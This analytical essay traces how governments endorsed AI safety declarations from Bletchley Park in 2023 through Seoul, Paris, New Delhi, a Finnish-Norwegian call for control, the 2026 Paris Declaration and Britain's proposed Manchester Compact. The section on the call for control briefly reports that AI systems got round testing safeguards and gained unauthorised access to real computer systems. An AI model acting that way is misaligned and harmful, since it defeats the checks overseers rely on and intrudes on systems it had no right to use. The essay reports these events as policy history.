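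The lack of enforceable promises weakens Truss's case, because Britain did not rely on Chinese compliance for its security and a broken promise would have done it little harm. But it also makes China's signature weak evidence of good faith, and Truss could fairly have asked what Britain gained from it. Her comparison with Huawei is less convincing, because a supplier inside the phone network has access that a conference delegate does not.

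Critics also had objections that did not depend on China breaking its word. Soon after Sunak announced the summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held an expert workshop on it. Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that one participant opposed inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive. Other guests might lose enthusiasm, disagreements might multiply, and people might avoid some topics with Chinese officials in the room.

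The first two fears did not stop the governments from agreeing on a text, although nobody can say how much stronger it would have been without China. The third fear was more serious, and Britain's arrangements for the second day suggest that its officials took it seriously. Garfinkel and Heim had proposed smaller side meetings as a partial remedy.

Cleverly's argument was about safety, but the declaration by itself did little to improve it. If danger could come from a Chinese model, Britain needed Chinese developers to act differently, and the declaration only encourages them to. His reasoning is a stronger case for talking to China than for valuing its signature on this declaration. Donelan's comparison with climate change similarly explains why countries need to act together, but doesn't show that they had begun to.

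Sunak had set himself the easier test of "at least trying" to engage the leading AI powers, and China's attendance was enough to meet it. He claimed more in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). He told reporters that some people had said Britain should not invite China, that others had said it would never get an agreement, and that "both were wrong". The endorsement refuted the second group but not the first, since Truss had argued that China's signature would be worthless, not that China would refuse to sign.

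The GovAI participants who favoured inviting China gave reasons that depended less on enforcement. They expected the OECD, the G7 and American-led meetings to exclude China, and thought the UN might struggle to make progress, so the summit could be a rare chance to include China. They also thought China would be more likely to adopt rules it could regard as partly its own. Fynn Heide, a participant who studied Chinese AI policy, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. Several prominent Chinese academics had already signed a public statement on the risks of AI.

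A non-binding text can serve this purpose, because the benefit comes from helping to write it and from the meetings that follow. The participants also worried that Chinese policy might be open to influence only for a short while. By November that period may already have been ending, as China arrived with its own initiative. A week after the summit, *We will work with global community on AI*, an article from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, was promoting the initiative's 11 proposals.

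Experts also disagreed about whether rivals could cooperate on AI at all. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported despite their hostility. Drexel replied that American diplomats often found that China put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate and space debris. He thought China might have joined the safety talks partly to gain time for its own AI development. Trager's example shows that enemies can agree on a common danger, but unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the 1968 treaty has binding obligations and international inspections.

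## How far the same governments stayed together in later declarations

The group that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration began to change at the next summit, six months later. Every major AI declaration since has included some of its members, but which ones signed has depended on the host, the subject and how much they had to commit to.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, ministers met in person on the second, and each group issued its own text. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list but invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

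In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders called for closer cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity, and supported creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the EU and ten countries: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Exactly the same group backed the safety testing statement of November 2023. Australia joined the outcome document but did not attend the leaders' session, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

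The match was probably not a coincidence. The leaders acknowledged the safety testing statement by name in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and set out plans to share research and information about models. The smaller group from the second day at Bletchley Park, rather than all 28 countries, was continuing the work on testing.

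The next day's Seoul Ministerial Statement had a much longer list of endorsers. In it, ministers agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU, one country fewer than signed at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland were missing, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

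China's absence was the most conspicuous because its officials had attended the talks. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was present at the ministerial meetings but not part of the agreement, and The Independent also noted that it took part without signing. Neither gave a reason, and China did not publicly explain its decision. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) suggests that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the official list does not include China.

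China may have found the ministers' practical plans harder to accept than the subject matter. The ministers wrote of models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, and at Bletchley Park China had itself called for testing and human control. But the ministers also intended to share evaluation datasets through their safety institutes and write testing guidelines together, building on priorities set the day before at a meeting without China. This is only a guess, and it does not account for Brazil or Ireland, though the EU's endorsement covered Ireland indirectly.

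### Paris, February 2025

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France, but by then the hosts had other priorities. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The signatories of the summit's main statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, called for AI that is accessible, open and trustworthy, for less concentration in the AI market, and for attention to jobs and the environment.

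Fifty-eight countries signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, including all 21 EU members that had been absent from Bletchley Park. Twenty-two of the 28 Bletchley countries signed. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's signature and the United States' absence reversed the positions the two largest AI powers had taken at Seoul.

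Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the statement did not go far enough in defining global governance or addressing AI's effect on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a growing industry. He also warned other leaders against cooperating on AI with "authoritarian regimes", which many took to mean China.

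Britain's explanation is somewhat inconsistent with its record, since the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain also signed, does not define global governance or mention national security either. But it does discuss dangerous capabilities and catastrophic harm at some length, so Britain may have objected to the change of subject as much as to any lack of precision.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Its declaration called for countries to share the benefits of AI more widely and for AI to be secure and trustworthy, mainly through voluntary initiatives. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. It was the first main summit text since the Bletchley Declaration that both the United States and China had endorsed.

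### The call for control, September 2026

The next text came from outside the summit series. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal after AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

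*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Ten of the countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other ten, including both organisers, had not. The United States, China, Britain, India, France and Japan were missing from this first list.

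Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. The text was still open for endorsement, so another country may have joined overnight. The higher figure could also come from counting Finland twice, since both its president and prime minister signed.

### The Paris Declaration, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, France brought together a smaller group that this time included companies. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security commits governments and developers to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, along with systems for incident reporting and early warning.

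The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments. Only five of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 are on the list: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The other four governments are Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. The EU is not listed, and neither the United States nor China signed. The published text gives no reasons and does not show which governments France had invited, so it is unclear from the text whether either country refused.

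The wording is firmer than in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments mostly "resolved" to cooperate and study. Here the developers "commit" to having mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Qualifications such as "where appropriate" remain, notably on outside evaluation of models.

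The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Of these, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had also backed the 2023 safety testing statement. Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services and xAI had backed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. No Chinese developer signed it either.

The companies that signed undertake to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the obvious authorities are American, but the United States did not sign the declaration and has not agreed under it to set any such standards. The companies can still publish their evaluations and build shutdown mechanisms by themselves, but the official oversight in the text depends on the American government.

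### The lists side by side

All seven governments in this table endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi declaration is not included.

| | Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Call for control, first list, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
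| China | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Original Bletchley countries, out of 28** | **10** | **25** | **22** | **10** | **5** |
| **All endorsing countries** | **10** | **27** | **58** | **20** | **9** |

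"No" means only that a government is not on the list. Kenya, India and Saudi Arabia did not reject the Seoul Declaration, which came from a small leaders' session. The United States and Britain attended the 2025 Paris summit and declined to sign, which is better evidence of disagreement.

Canada is the only one of the 28 countries on all five lists. Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Philippines each appear on only one, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Britain, which began the series, is on three.

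The two texts of autumn 2026 are more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration and attracted governments that had not been at Bletchley Park, such as Norway and Finland, so the falling numbers do not show a steady loss of interest in AI safety. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, both endorsed the general texts at Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but neither is on the lists for the more specific proposals of September and November 2026. The United States also refused to endorse the 2025 text, although its wording was general.

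### The scientific report and its panel

The Bletchley group's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which began as the "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio. It was meant to summarise existing research on the risks of advanced AI without recommending policies. In his closing speech at Bletchley Park, Sunak said every country had committed to nominate experts. He compared the plan with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body through which governments and scientists assess climate research.

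Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, while Bengio and a separate group of academics write the report. Governments can therefore take part without having to negotiate the conclusions as they would a declaration.

Britain opened the panel to countries beyond the Bletchley signatories. The UK government said in November 2023 that it would include representatives of the countries at the summit "and other partner countries". An editor's note in one version of that announcement lists the supporting countries, including China and every other Bletchley signatory, as well as Mexico. The note puts Mexico among the countries "represented", but neither the declaration nor the list of confirmed attendees includes it, so Mexico may have been only a partner in the report.

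By July 2026 more than thirty governments had nominated members of the panel, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and over 100 experts were involved in the report. The panel had therefore grown beyond the 28 countries and the EU, but only slightly if most of them took up their places. It is unclear from this total whether they all did, or whether every government that nominated someone in 2023 still takes part.

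In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments welcomed continued work on the report and looked forward to the full version, which appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. China did not endorse the Seoul statement, and the United States and Britain did not endorse the one in Paris. The report gave all three a common scientific reference even when they could not agree on a political text.

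### China's cooperation organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026, ahead of the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chinese state media described it as a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body to promote global AI governance. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan among the countries that signed. None of these three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

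At the conference, President Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI. He objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. He also offered developing countries practical help, including 5,000 training opportunities over five years and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning tool.

Xi returned to the themes of the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had brought to Bletchley Park. China now has an organisation to pursue them through, a standing body that can keep working between summits. The Bletchley signatories never set up such a body as a group.

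George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who attended the conference, told Ng and Chan that the organisation could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework, launched in late 2025, for cooperation on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan and the Philippines, all of which also signed the Bletchley Declaration. These six countries are now working with the United States on supplies that it is trying to keep from China, the other leading AI power.

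Governments have not split neatly into two camps, however. Kazakhstan joined both the Shanghai agreement in July and the Finnish and Norwegian call for control in September. China and the United States also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to bring a wider group together again. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

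Much of this is already in the Paris Declaration, which Britain had signed three weeks earlier. The main change is who would agree to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, but that it needs the United States and China to agree.

The case for including both is strong. Like the Paris Declaration, a compact without them would leave out the governments best placed to supervise most of the leading developers. The G20 also has an advantage over an invitation-only summit because the United States and China are already members, so Britain would not have to defend inviting either.

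The G20's membership creates other difficulties. Fifteen of its 19 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but Russia did not. The G20 normally works by consensus, so Britain would probably also need Russia's agreement, which it did not openly seek in 2023. Thirteen Bletchley countries, including Kenya, are not G20 members in their own right.

Consensus could also weaken the text. China stayed out of the Seoul agreement on risk thresholds, and the United States objected to heavy regulation in Paris, so a version acceptable to both might include little about independent checks. Britain could instead write firmer rules with the governments already willing to accept them and try to add both countries later, at the risk that neither would join.

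The choice also matters for British law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill at home. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end up waiting for the United States and China before it regulates its own companies.
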